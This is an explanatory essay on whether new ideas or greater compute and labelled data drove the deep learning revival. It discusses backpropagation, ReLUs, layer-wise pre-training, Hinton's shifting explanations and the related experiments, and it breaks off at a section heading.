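# New ideas or more compute and data: what caused the deep learning revival

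## The revival and the two explanations of it

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses artificial neural networks with many layers. Its core methods are old, and by the end of the 1980s researchers were already using them to train multilayer networks on practical tasks. But for much of the 1990s and 2000s, most researchers preferred other techniques. Neural networks became central to AI research again between about 2006 and 2015, and the turning point was an image-recognition contest in 2012.

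Researchers disagree about what brought neural networks back. Some credit new ideas about how to design or train them. Others hold that the old ideas were sound and needed only faster computers, larger collections of examples, or both. Forecasters care about the answer because they can extrapolate trends in computing prices to estimate roughly when a stalled approach to AI that lacks only computing power will start to work. Discoveries follow no such trend, so it is much harder to estimate when an approach that needs a new idea will work.

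### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result goes to the next layer. In image recognition, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels, and the last produces one score for each category, such as "house" or "cat". In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The weights usually start as random numbers, and training changes them until the scores are right.

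This usually takes labelled data, that is, examples that come with the correct answer. For each example the training program measures the error, the distance between the network's output and the correct answer. It then has to find out, for every weight, how much a small change would raise or lower that error. Backpropagation is the method that computes all these quantities together, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set it out as two passes. In the forward pass, the example runs through the network from input to output. The backward pass starts from the error at the output and works back a layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus. For a weight w on the connection from unit i to unit j, it yields

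∂E/∂w = (∂E/∂xⱼ) · yᵢ

where E is the error, xⱼ is the sum arriving at unit j and yᵢ is the output of unit i. To go down one more layer, the program multiplies each ∂E/∂xⱼ by the weight between i and j, adds the results over all the units that i feeds, and multiplies by the slope of unit i's own function. Each weight then takes a small step against its gradient, Δw = −ε · ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small positive number. The cycle repeats many times over the training examples.

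The slope in that calculation matters a good deal in deep networks. Older networks used S-shaped functions such as the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose slope never exceeds one quarter and is close to zero for large inputs. Across ten layers, the slopes alone can shrink the signal by a factor of a million, so the early layers hardly change unless large weights compensate. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is exactly one whenever the unit is active. The review *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) reports that networks with many layers typically learn much faster with ReLUs.

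A network with many weights can also overfit, which means it learns accidental patterns in its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Researchers check for this by testing the network on examples held back from training. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reports that a network trained to read postal codes misread 1.1% of its training digits and 3.4% of the test digits. Using more labelled data or fewer adjustable weights narrows such a gap.

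Convolution reduces the number of weights in a network. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, since a detector for a vertical edge should be as useful in one corner as in another. In the postal-code network, each filter covered 5 by 5 pixels, and 576 units at different positions shared one set of 26 weights. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights. Le Cun and colleagues argued that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have had far too many weights to generalise correctly.

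Nearly all of this arithmetic is multiplication and addition. In a multilayer perceptron, most of the computation is matrix multiplication, as the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* explains. The units within a layer do not depend on one another, so a machine can compute them all at the same time. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote in 1986 that their procedure would suit "parallel hardware". An ordinary processor carries out a calculation largely in sequence. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which chip makers designed for drawing video-game scenes, contains hundreds of small calculating units that work simultaneously. In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for other purposes.

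Estimates of how much this helped vary. LeCun and colleagues put the gain at 10 or 20 times for the speech networks of about 2009. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history in the newsletter Understanding AI, puts it at hundreds of times for the image network of 2012. The figures are for different tasks, and any such ratio also depends on how carefully the program for the ordinary processor was tuned.

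### From 1986 to 2012

Several groups discovered backpropagation independently in the 1970s and 1980s, and the 1986 paper made it popular. Digit-reading networks followed from 1989, and by the late 1990s a descendant of them was reading over 10% of the cheques in the United States. But in those years most machine-learning researchers abandoned neural networks. Many believed that training would get stuck in poor local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves. Rumelhart and colleagues, however, had reported in 1986 that this very rarely happened. Support vector machines, which separate categories with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, became a favourite alternative. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt recall in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that the organisers of Neural Information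 Processing Systems, a leading conference, remarked in 2000 that the words "neural networks" in a submission's title were negatively correlated with acceptance.

Interest in deep networks revived around 2006, when *A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) and a paper by Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) presented methods of pre-training, which prepares a deep network one layer at a time on unlabelled data before ordinary training begins. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, and from 2010 an annual contest used part of it. Entries based on support vector machines won the first two contests. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported that a convolutional network won the 2012 contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against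 26.2% for the runner-up. Most computer-vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two.

### Ideas, compute and labelled data

According to the ideas explanation, deep networks did not work in the 1990s because nobody knew how to train them. If the initial random weights were small, the early layers received almost no training signal, and if they were large, training ended in poor solutions. Hinton and Salakhutdinov argued that ordinary training works well only when the initial weights are close to a good solution, and that finding such weights required a different kind of algorithm. Pre-training was such an algorithm. Researchers later added ReLUs and dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random units during training. On this view, a faster computer in 1995 would mostly have produced the same failures sooner.

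Those who credit compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, point out that network designs changed little. Understanding AI finds few architectural differences between the 2012 network and the convolutional networks of the 1990s. The main difference is size, since a document-reading network of 1998 had about 60,000 weights and the 2012 network had 60 million. Training the larger network took five to six days on two GPUs, and no chip of the early 1990s had comparable power. In this view, the pessimists of the 1990s were judging a sound method by versions that were far too small.

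The case for labelled data as a cause of the revival rests on overfitting. A very large network can fit a small set of examples without learning much that carries over to new ones, and until shortly before 2012, collections of labelled images typically held only tens of thousands. Even ImageNet was small for such a network. Naming one category out of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits, so the labels on the contest's 1.2 million training images supplied about 12 million bits to constrain 60 million weights. A defender of this view would say that a 1995 laboratory given a room full of modern GPUs would have had nothing suitable to train on.

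People often treat compute and data as one thing, partly because training on more examples takes more operations. In the lecture *Why is deep learning taking off*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng says that "scale" has driven progress, meaning both the size of the network and the amount of data. But a laboratory can also use more operations on the same examples, by enlarging the network or going through the examples more often. Compute and data also grow for different reasons. Chip makers improve processors for many customers, and AI researchers benefit without doing anything, whereas somebody has to decide to label a million photographs and pay for it. Li's group calculated that students would need more than 18 years to build ImageNet. Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, cut that to two years.

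Ideas often reduce the amount of compute or data a network needs. ReLUs save compute because the network reaches the same error in fewer steps. Convolution saves data because the designer builds in a fact about images that the network would otherwise have to learn from examples. Some cases are harder to classify. Simard and colleagues made extra training digits by randomly warping the existing ones, as an unsteady hand might, and cut a multilayer perceptron's error from 1.6% to 0.7%. The warping is an idea, but it produces labelled data, and training on that data took compute. They could run hundreds of passes through the training set, on hardware about thirty times as fast as that of eight years before.

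### What it means to say that one of them was the cause

Calling something a cause of the revival implies a claim about what would have happened without it. This raises the questions of what the new ideas would have achieved with the old compute and data, and what the old ideas would have achieved with the new compute and data. The answers, along with the results of the two combinations that did occur, fill a four-cell table.

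| | Compute and labelled data of about 1990 | Compute and labelled data of about 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ideas of about 1990** | Happened: networks read digits, but do poorly on larger and more complex images | Did not happen: an old network, trained on GPUs with ImageNet |
| **Ideas of about 2012** | Did not happen: ReLUs, dropout and pre-training on a workstation with a few thousand images | Happened: the ImageNet result |

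Only the combinations in the top left and bottom right cells actually occurred, and both explanations fit them equally well. The disagreement is about the other two. If an old network does nearly as well as the 2012 one when given modern resources, the new ideas were unnecessary. The revival could have happened without modern resources if the new ideas would have produced a comparable success on the machines and datasets of 1990. It may also be that neither combination works well, in which case the revival needed both ideas and resources. Separating compute from labelled data doubles the table to eight cells, six of which describe combinations that never happened.

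Even with every cell of the table filled in, we may not be able to divide the credit into percentages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that new ideas make a network 10 times as capable on some scale, new resources make it 100 times as capable, and the two effects multiply.

| | Old resources | New resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Old ideas** | 1 | 100 |
| **New ideas** | 10 | 1,000 |

The total gain is 999. If the ideas come first, they add 9 and the resources add 990, so the ideas get less than 1% of the credit. If the resources come first, they add 99 and the ideas add 900, or 90% of the total. The table doesn't favour either order. Averaging the two gives the ideas about 45%, but other conventions for dividing credit would give different figures.

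Counting in factors of ten removes the difficulty only if the ideas multiply capability by the same amount on small machines as on large ones. Ideas then contribute one factor of ten and resources two, so the ideas' share is a third whichever comes first. If the ideas only double capability on the old resources, so that the bottom left cell holds 2 instead of 10, their share is about 10% if they come first and 33% if they come second. An idea whose benefit changes with the amount of compute is scale-dependent.

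We can sometimes say whether the revival would have happened without the new ideas, or without the added compute and data, even when no definite percentage of it can be assigned to either. Suppose that other researchers take notice only when capability reaches 500. In the table above, neither the ideas nor the resources reach that level alone, so removing either one prevents the revival, and each is fully a cause of it. If the threshold were 50, the resources would have been enough by themselves. The answer therefore depends partly on whether the revival means a network that works, one that beats its rivals, or one that beats them by enough to change people's minds.

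The answer also depends on where one draws the line between old and new ideas. Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation are old if the line is 1990 but new if it is 1985. Ideas also depended partly on the resources available. A researcher with a faster computer can try more ideas in a month, and Simard and colleagues suspected that some of the specialised training techniques in the literature existed only because computers had been slow. Anyone today can train a network with ReLUs using the compute and data available in 1990, but it is much less clear that researchers limited to those resources would have come up with ReLUs or seen a reason to keep them.

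## What researchers said, and how old the methods and datasets were

Several people who trained neural networks both before and after the revival have explained why they think the method disappointed in the 1990s and succeeded later. Geoffrey Hinton's explanation matters most, since he co-wrote the 1986 paper on backpropagation, the 2006 papers on pre-training and the 2012 ImageNet paper. His explanation changed a good deal over the years.

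### Hinton's explanations since 2007

In 2007 Hinton mostly blamed the training method. A slide from a tutorial he gave that year is headed *What is wrong with back-propagation?* Backpropagation, it says, needs labelled data, although almost all data are unlabelled. It is also very slow in networks with several hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and can get stuck in poor local minima. The proposed solution was pre-training. According to the tutorial's NeurIPS abstract, *Deep Belief Nets*, a network that had first learned from large unlabelled datasets could then do very well with small labelled ones. In *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, the undated abstract of another talk, Hinton argued that learning from unlabelled examples was necessary, because human object recognition uses about a trillion synapses and a competitive computer system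 would probably need a similar number of weights.

Five years later, in a 2012 online course, Hinton told students that backpropagation had not worked well in the 1990s mainly because computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. He added that researchers had typically started deep networks with weights that were too small, but he concluded that the limitation had been practical, not theoretical.

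Students now often see a list with larger numbers and one more fault. Skynet Today's *A Brief History of Neural Nets and Deep Learning*, by Andrey Kurenkov (2020), credits Hinton with four points: labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers initialised the weights "in a stupid way", and they used the wrong type of non-linearity, meaning the function that each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. Kurenkov names no talk or paper as the origin of the list. He first published his history as blog posts in 2015, so the list probably goes back at least that far. Gao's university lecture slides, *A brief history of deep learning*, repeat the four points almost word for word and cite Kurenkov's article.

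The change from thousands to millions need not be a contradiction, because the course dealt with the 1990s and the list may refer to 1986. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they become a thousand times faster in 15 years, which is about the time from 1986 to the late 1990s plus the three years from 2012 to 2015. The figures for data also depend on which datasets one compares. Hinton (2018), in *UTCAA Lecture*, recalled that typical problems of the 1990s had a few thousand training examples. The ImageNet contest supplied hundreds of times as many, and the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images is thousands of times as large. All these numbers are orders of magnitude, and neither the course nor the list gives a calculation behind them.

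The two methodological faults on the list match findings that Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published in 2010. According to Kurenkov, they found that the usual non-linearity was a poor choice, and that random starting weights work much better if their scale differs from layer to layer. But the winning network in 2012 did not need different scales for different layers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the network drew the starting weights of every layer from the same distribution.

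"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" was republished in 2017 with a new prologue that doesn't mention faults of method. It says that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". The technical part of the paper gives more credit to ideas. It ranks the network's unusual features by importance, puts ReLUs first, and says that experiments with such large networks would not have been possible with traditional units. The two statements are compatible if ReLUs mainly saved time. The paper puts the saving at "several times", and a factor of between four and eight equals two or three doublings of computer speed, or roughly three to four and a half years of waiting. In that case ReLUs were necessary in 2012 but would not have been a few years later.

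Hinton also gave ideas a small role in his other accounts from this period. In his slides from about 2017, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, he credited a lot of data, a lot of compute and "a few technical tricks". In the 2018 lecture he mentioned "some technical things" but said that computer speed and the size of datasets had mattered most. In his lecture for the 2018 Turing Award, he named the technical advances as pre-training, dropout and ReLUs, and called the increase in compute the deciding factor. He thought much of the credit belonged to people who collected large databases, such as Fei-Fei Li, and people who made computers fast, such as David Patterson.

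Hinton described much the same problems before and after 2012, but he changed his explanation of them. In 2007 he was already saying that labels were scarce and that deep networks took too long to train, but he treated both as defects of backpropagation that a better algorithm should get around. His *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, another undated abstract, gave the lack of labelled data as one reason deep networks had fallen out of favour and offered pre-training as the solution. After 2012 he attributed the same shortages to the datasets and the computers. "It turned out it was mainly a question of scale," he told the journalist Nicholas Thompson.

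The 2012 result gave him a good reason to change his mind about pre-training, because the network started from random weights and learned from labelled images. But the network also used ReLUs and dropout, so he had less reason to discount the other new ideas.

Some of the details reflect hindsight. In Galanos and Hinton (2024), an interview about the history of AI at Edinburgh, Hinton calls the fear of local minima a myth. He says people believed in it for years without ever checking whether the error around a trained network really rose in every direction. But his own 2007 slide listed local minima among the faults of backpropagation. The 2017 prologue says that "many researchers" had wrongly thought it too difficult to train a deep network from random weights, a view much like the one Hinton and Salakhutdinov had argued for in 2006.

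It's hard to say which way Hinton's interests would push him. He helped invent pre-training, so he gave up some credit by attributing the revival to chips and datasets, which makes his change of mind more believable. But he also helped popularise backpropagation, and he could also gain credit if the 1986 method was right all along. Hinton (2015) still credited pre-training in *Deep Learning*, saying that it "initiated a revival of research" on deep networks. This can be true even if the networks that later succeeded did not need pre-training, because it is a claim about what researchers chose to work on.

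### Other participants

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville take a similar view in their textbook, which includes the chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*. They write that algorithms from the 1980s work quite well, and that perhaps these algorithms simply needed too much computation to experiment with on the hardware of the time.

Jeff Dean, who later led AI research at Google, wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 about training neural networks on parallel computers. He later recalled thinking that a few dozen processors would be enough, when the method needed about a million times as much compute. Hinton told Galanos that in the 1970s it was plausible that computers would become a hundred or even a thousand times faster, but not a million times.

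Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group developed several widely used kinds of network, dates the ideas much earlier than most histories do. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) writes that virtually all the fundamental concepts of modern AI are from before 2000. He dates ReLUs to 1969, backpropagation to 1970, the first deep convolutional network to 1979 and pre-training to 1991. Shun-Ichi Amari was already training a five-layer network in the late 1960s, when compute was, by Schmidhuber's account, billions of times more expensive than it is now. One section of the history is titled "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", and his group tested a version of that claim in 2010 by training large, plain networks on GPUs. Schmidhuber acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest, since the history features his own team's work prominently.

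The revival may still have needed new ideas even if his dates are right, because researchers also had to learn which old ideas helped. Kurenkov reports that three groups looked for the best non-linearity around 2010 and were surprised to find it was the ReLU.

Fei-Fei Li's view is stronger evidence than most recollections because she acted on it before anyone knew the outcome. Kurenkov recounts that she set out to collect images for most of the concepts in WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. The goal was 50 million images, and the first release in 2009 had 3.2 million. She is unlikely to have spent years on this unless she believed computer vision lacked data. But ImageNet could be used with any method, and support vector machines won the first two contests, so her decision is only weak evidence of what neural networks in particular had lacked.

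In 1995, two leading researchers made written bets about neural networks. Larry Jackel, who headed a research department at Bell Labs, bet Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, that by 2000 people would have a theory of why large networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both men lost, and neither bet mentioned how fast computers would become. However, Hinton recalled in 2018 that sceptics in the 1980s had already heard the argument that bigger computers and more data would help, and had replied that the method did not work.

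The researchers involved can report which methods they tried and what they expected. But none of them saw an old network trained in 1990 with modern compute and data, or a modern network trained with old compute and data, so their statements about those cases are informed guesses.

In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and predicted another age of research from 2026. This is consistent with the 2017 prologue, which he also signed, because the prologue explains what deep networks lacked before 2012 and his periods describe what researchers concentrated on afterwards. His first period may suggest that new ideas still mattered once GPUs and large datasets were available. But compute also grew rapidly in those years, so we can't tell from the label how much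 of the progress came from research. Sutskever also has an interest in promoting research, since he founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose strategy depends on it and which has far less money than the largest AI companies.

Hinton also distinguishes between past and future progress. In the 2020 interview *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton*, he said that further progress would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" as well as a massive increase in scale.

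### The ages of algorithms and datasets

The dates of methods and datasets provide a check on these recollections. MIT Technology Review remarked on how old the key ideas of deep learning are, and the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross tried to measure this. In his 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he counted how many years before each of six well-known AI successes the main algorithm and the main dataset had appeared.

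| Success | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994: speech recognition | Hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| 1997: Deep Blue beats the chess champion Garry Kasparov | NegaScout, a method of searching through moves | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005: Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) from the web and news | 0 |
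| 2011: IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts, which combines specialised models | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and other sites | 1 |
| 2014: GoogLeNet recognises objects | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| 2015: DeepMind's program plays Atari games | Q-learning, which learns from rewards | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
| **Average** | | **18.2** | | **2.7** |

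Wissner-Gross suggested that many breakthroughs came only once a large, high-quality dataset appeared, and that the algorithms had often been published earlier but not used. He offered this as a hypothesis, and the table is weak evidence for it.

Wissner-Gross counts all six cases as successes, including speech recognition, which he says reached human level in 1994, although neural networks brought another large drop in errors around 2012. Finding out what usually holds AI back would also require looking at failures. For example, Sebastian Thrun trained a neural network to play chess in 1995, and it remained far weaker than a standard program. According to Kurenkov, Thrun blamed speed, because computing a large network took about a hundred times as long as the standard program's method of judging a position. By Wissner-Gross's dates, the collection of grandmaster games already existed.

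The ages also depend on how Wissner-Gross dated each item, which was inconsistent. He dates an algorithm by its earliest ancestor but Watson's documents by their latest update, one year before the contest. Wikipedia began in 2001, and Project Gutenberg, another of Watson's sources, began in 1971. Counting from 2001 raises the average age of the datasets from 2.7 years to 4.2, and counting from 1971 raises it to 9.2. GoogLeNet's algorithm is 25 years old if we count from 1989, but two if we count from the 2012 network with its ReLUs and dropout. Counting it from 2012 lowers the average age of the algorithms from 18.2 years to 14.3, while counting it from 1979, Schmidhuber's date for convolutional networks, would raise the average to 19.8.

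The algorithms are still older than the datasets after each of these corrections. But Wissner-Gross describes five of the six algorithms as a "variant" of the original, and the comparison leaves out whatever the variant added. If the later changes were necessary, the algorithm that produced the result was much newer than the table shows.

Some of the datasets are young because researchers built them for the task. The Arcade Learning Environment is a set of Atari games for testing learning programs, and nobody could report a score on it before it existed. It is also not a dataset in the usual sense, because the learning program produces its own training data by playing. If researchers build a dataset because a problem seems to be coming within reach, the dataset will be young when the problem is solved, whether or not a lack of data was the obstacle.

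The comparison leaves out compute, although its age would be similar to that of the datasets. The GPUs that trained the 2012 ImageNet network had been on sale for about two years. A translation program on a 1988 computer could have done little with 1.8 trillion tokens, and Deep Blue relied on search, which examines more positions on a faster machine. The argument that data was the limiting factor would therefore apply to hardware too.

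Wissner-Gross also wrote that, with the right datasets, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standardised examinations and write long creative works within a few years. Language models have since done both, but they used far more compute than anyone was using in 2016, and a new network design, the transformer, which Google researchers proposed in 2017. Their success does not show that only data had been missing.

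Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025) makes a similar argument with newer examples. It links each of four breakthroughs to a new source of data:

- the 2012 network to ImageNet;
- the transformer to the text of the web;
- the chatbot training methods of 2022 to people's judgements of which answers are good;
- the reasoning models of 2024 to "verifiers", such as calculators and compilers, that can check a model's output.

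The essay argues that the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s.

However, the essay dates a source of data from when researchers first used it at scale, whereas Wissner-Gross dates it from when it became available. By his measure, two of the newer examples suggest that something other than data was missing, since the web held vast amounts of text long before 2017 and compilers are older than backpropagation. The essay also describes transformers as having "unlocked" training on the internet, which credits the new design with part of the result.

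The essay's best evidence that designs hardly matter is that researchers spent about a year adjusting a different design, called a state-space model, until it matched a transformer trained on the same data. This suggests that the transformer was replaceable. But the replacement was itself a modern design that had gone through hundreds of adjustments, so the result is weak evidence of how a network from the 1990s would have done. The essay also predicts that Google will train models on YouTube's videos once the models are efficient enough or computers are powerful enough. The videos already exist, so the limit in that case is compute or the algorithm.

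## Experiments on layer-by-layer pre-training, 2006 to 2012

Pre-training was the first idea to get credit for the revival. As late as 2010, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* that all the successful methods for training deep networks relied on learning one layer at a time without labels. The network that won the ImageNet contest two years later did not use pre-training. Between 2010 and 2012, researchers in Montreal and Toronto ran experiments on what pre-training did and what could replace it.

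### How the 2006 method worked

The building block is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with two layers. Its visible units hold the data, such as the pixels of an image, and its hidden units learn to represent patterns in the data. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, with the same weight in both directions, but units in the same layer do not connect to each other. Each unit is either on or off, and the probability that it turns on is the logistic function of a constant plus the weighted sum of its inputs.

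Training needs no labels. It changes the weights so that the network, if left to run freely, would produce images like those in the training set. For the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j, the change is

Δwᵢⱼ = ε (⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩model)

where ε is a small positive number. The first average is how often both units are on when a training image sets the visible units, and the second is how often both are on when the network runs freely. An exact value for the second average would take too long, because the program would have to update the two layers in turn until their statistics settled. Hinton and colleagues used a shortcut called contrastive divergence, which stops after the network has made a rough reconstruction of the training image and takes the second average from that.

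One such machine learns only one layer of features. To get a deep network, they stacked several:

1. Train a restricted Boltzmann machine on the pixels.
2. Freeze its weights, run every training image through it and record what the hidden units do.
3. Use these records as the data for a second machine, and train that.
4. Repeat for as many layers as required.
5. Adjust the weights of all the layers together, a stage known as fine-tuning.

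Hinton and colleagues proved that adding a layer cannot reduce a lower bound on the probability the model assigns to the training data. The proof assumes exact training, so it does not strictly cover the shortcut they used in practice.

Their network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. It had three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights. Layer-by-layer training took a few hours per layer on an ordinary processor and gave a test error of 2.49%. Fine-tuning reduced this to 1.25%, and the whole process took about a week.

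The fine-tuning in that paper didn't use backpropagation either. Other researchers mostly adopted a simpler version, which Hinton (2024) also describes in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*. This version copies the learned weights into an ordinary network, adds a final layer with one output per category and trains the whole network by backpropagation on labelled examples.

The argument for learning from images first was that labels contain little information. The 60,000 digit labels supply about 200,000 bits to constrain 1.7 million weights. A 784-pixel image contains far more information than its label, and a network that has to model the whole image can use all of it.

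The improvement on digits was small. Support vector machines had reached an error rate of 1.4% on the same task, and the best plain networks trained by backpropagation had reached about 1.5%, or about 26 more mistakes in 10,000 digits than the pre-trained network made. None of these programs used information about which pixels were neighbours. Convolutional networks, which use that information, had already reached 0.95%, and 0.4% when trained with the warped digits of Simard and colleagues. They had several layers and learned by ordinary backpropagation from random weights, so at least one kind of deep network did not need pre-training even in 2006. The plain networks in the comparison had only one or two hidden layers, so the result did not show whether backpropagation would fail in deeper ones.

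### Why pre-training helped

Erhan and colleagues trained plain networks with one to five hidden layers on MNIST, with and without pre-training, and repeated the runs with up to 400 sets of random starting weights. Without pre-training, adding layers beyond the second raised the error, and they could not get networks with five hidden layers to learn at all. With pre-training, the error fell steadily up to four layers and rose at five.

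They then compared possible reasons. Pre-training makes the weights larger, and perhaps ordinary training just needs larger starting weights. To check, they recorded the distribution of the pre-trained weights in each layer and gave new networks random weights drawn from the same distribution, so that the weights were the right size but had none of the learned pattern.

| Starting weights | Test error, one hidden layer | Test error, two hidden layers |
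|---|---|---|
| Usual random weights | 1.81% | 1.77% |
| Random weights with the pre-trained distribution | 1.94% | 1.69% |
| Pre-trained weights | 1.41% | 1.37% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from the pattern. A good pattern could make it easier for training to reduce the error on the training examples, or it could lead to solutions that work better on new examples, as methods against overfitting do. The evidence on MNIST favoured the second explanation. When Erhan and colleagues compared networks with the same training error, the pre-trained ones did better on the test digits. Pre-training also made networks with small layers worse, which makes sense if it acts as a restriction, since small networks are already restricted. A penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, did not improve results nearly as much.

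Methods against overfitting usually matter less as the training set grows. If this were also true of pre-training, it would have been a substitute for labelled data, and large collections such as ImageNet would have made it unnecessary. Erhan and colleagues tested this with a practically endless supply of digits, made by warping the MNIST images. The networks without pre-training trained on 10 million labelled examples, while the pre-trained networks got 2.5 million updates without labels and 7.5 million with them.

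The advantage of pre-training did not shrink as the number of examples grew. A pre-trained network with one hidden layer made fewer errors on its training examples, so at this scale pre-training also helped fit the data. Erhan and colleagues suggested that the first steps of training largely determine which region of possible weights a network ends up in, and that later examples rarely move it out, however many there are.

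This is only limited evidence against the idea that labelled data alone replaced pre-training, because this part of the study used a single random start, and 10 million warped copies of 60,000 digits are less varied than 10 million separately written ones. The networks without pre-training were also handicapped by their starting weights, which were chosen at random using a common rule of thumb. A second paper from the same laboratory showed that year that this rule works poorly for deep networks.

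### Simpler ways to train deep networks

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, worked out how random starting weights affect a signal as it passes through many layers. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by an independent random weight, and the weights and inputs both average zero. The variance of the sum is then n · Var(W) times the variance of the inputs, where Var(W) is the variance of the weights. As long as the units operate where their activation function has a slope of about one, every layer multiplies the variance by a factor of this form.

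To keep the signal at a constant size in the forward pass, n · Var(W) has to equal one, with n as the number of units that feed into the layer. The same reasoning holds for the error signal in the backward pass, except that n is now the number of units in the layer itself. Both conditions can hold only if the layers have the same width, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

Var(W) = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

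The rule of thumb was to draw weights uniformly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives them a variance of 1/(3n). Each layer then cuts the variance of the signal to a third. After five layers, the signal has 1/243 of its original variance and about a sixteenth of its original typical size. When the layers are equally wide, the correction multiplies all the starting weights by √3, or about 1.7.

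They also found a problem with the logistic function, whose output lies between 0 and 1. Early in training, the lower layers produce nothing useful, so training pushes the outputs of the last hidden layer towards zero. The logistic curve is nearly flat there, so hardly any error signal gets through to the layers below. A network with four hidden layers needed about 100 rounds of training to recover, and one with five never did. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, avoids this problem because it is steepest where its output is zero.

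The test errors below are for networks with five hidden layers and no pre-training. The shapes are computer-generated triangles, parallelograms and ellipses. Both sets of photographs contain very small images in ten categories.

| Units and starting weights | Shapes | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, usual weights | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% | 70.66% |
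| Tanh, usual weights | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.90% | 70.58% |
| Tanh, corrected weights | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% | 68.57% |

The two changes made a very large difference on the shapes and a modest one on the photographs. Glorot and Bengio concluded that keeping signals at a steady size removes "a good part" of the gap between ordinary deep networks and pre-trained ones. Erhan and colleagues' finding that the size of the weights explained little doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because they checked only networks with at most two hidden layers, in which a wrong factor has little chance to build up.

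*Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (Martens, 2010), from Toronto, changed the training algorithm instead. Gradient descent, the usual method, follows the slope of the error and ignores its curvature, so it works badly when the error forms a long, narrow valley. Large steps bounce between the walls, while small steps barely advance along the floor, and training can appear to have reached a local minimum when it has not. Newton's method divides the slope in each direction by the curvature, so it takes short steps across the valley and long ones along it.

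Newton's method needs the curvature for every pair of weights, which for the digit network of 2006 would be a table of nearly 3 trillion numbers. Hessian-free optimisation avoids building this table by finding the curvature along one direction at a time, for example by comparing the gradients at two nearby points. A single step may need hundreds of these calculations. Optimisation specialists had studied the method for decades before Martens adapted it to neural networks and ran it on GPUs.

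The test tasks came from Hinton and Salakhutdinov's 2006 paper on pre-training. The tasks used auto-encoders, networks that compress an image in a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. On images of synthetic curves, pre-training followed by conventional fine-tuning gave a test error of 0.82, and Martens's method gave 0.20 from random weights. On digits, when both methods included a penalty on large weights, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.61 and 2.55. Applying Martens's method to a pre-trained network lowered the digit error to 2.28. Pre-training was no longer necessary for fitting the training data, though it could still help on new images. Martens also concluded that bad local minima were not a serious obstacle in practice, at least for a method as strong as this one.

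By 2013, researchers had reached similar results on such tasks with a simpler method: ordinary gradient descent with well-scaled random starting weights and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

The ReLU was simpler still. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) found that ReLU networks did as well as tanh networks or better. They presented the result as a milestone in closing the performance gap between networks with and without pre-training. By then Schmidhuber's group had trained a large digit network without pre-training, and speech recognition developers later dropped pre-training too.

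### Whether pre-training was a cause of the revival

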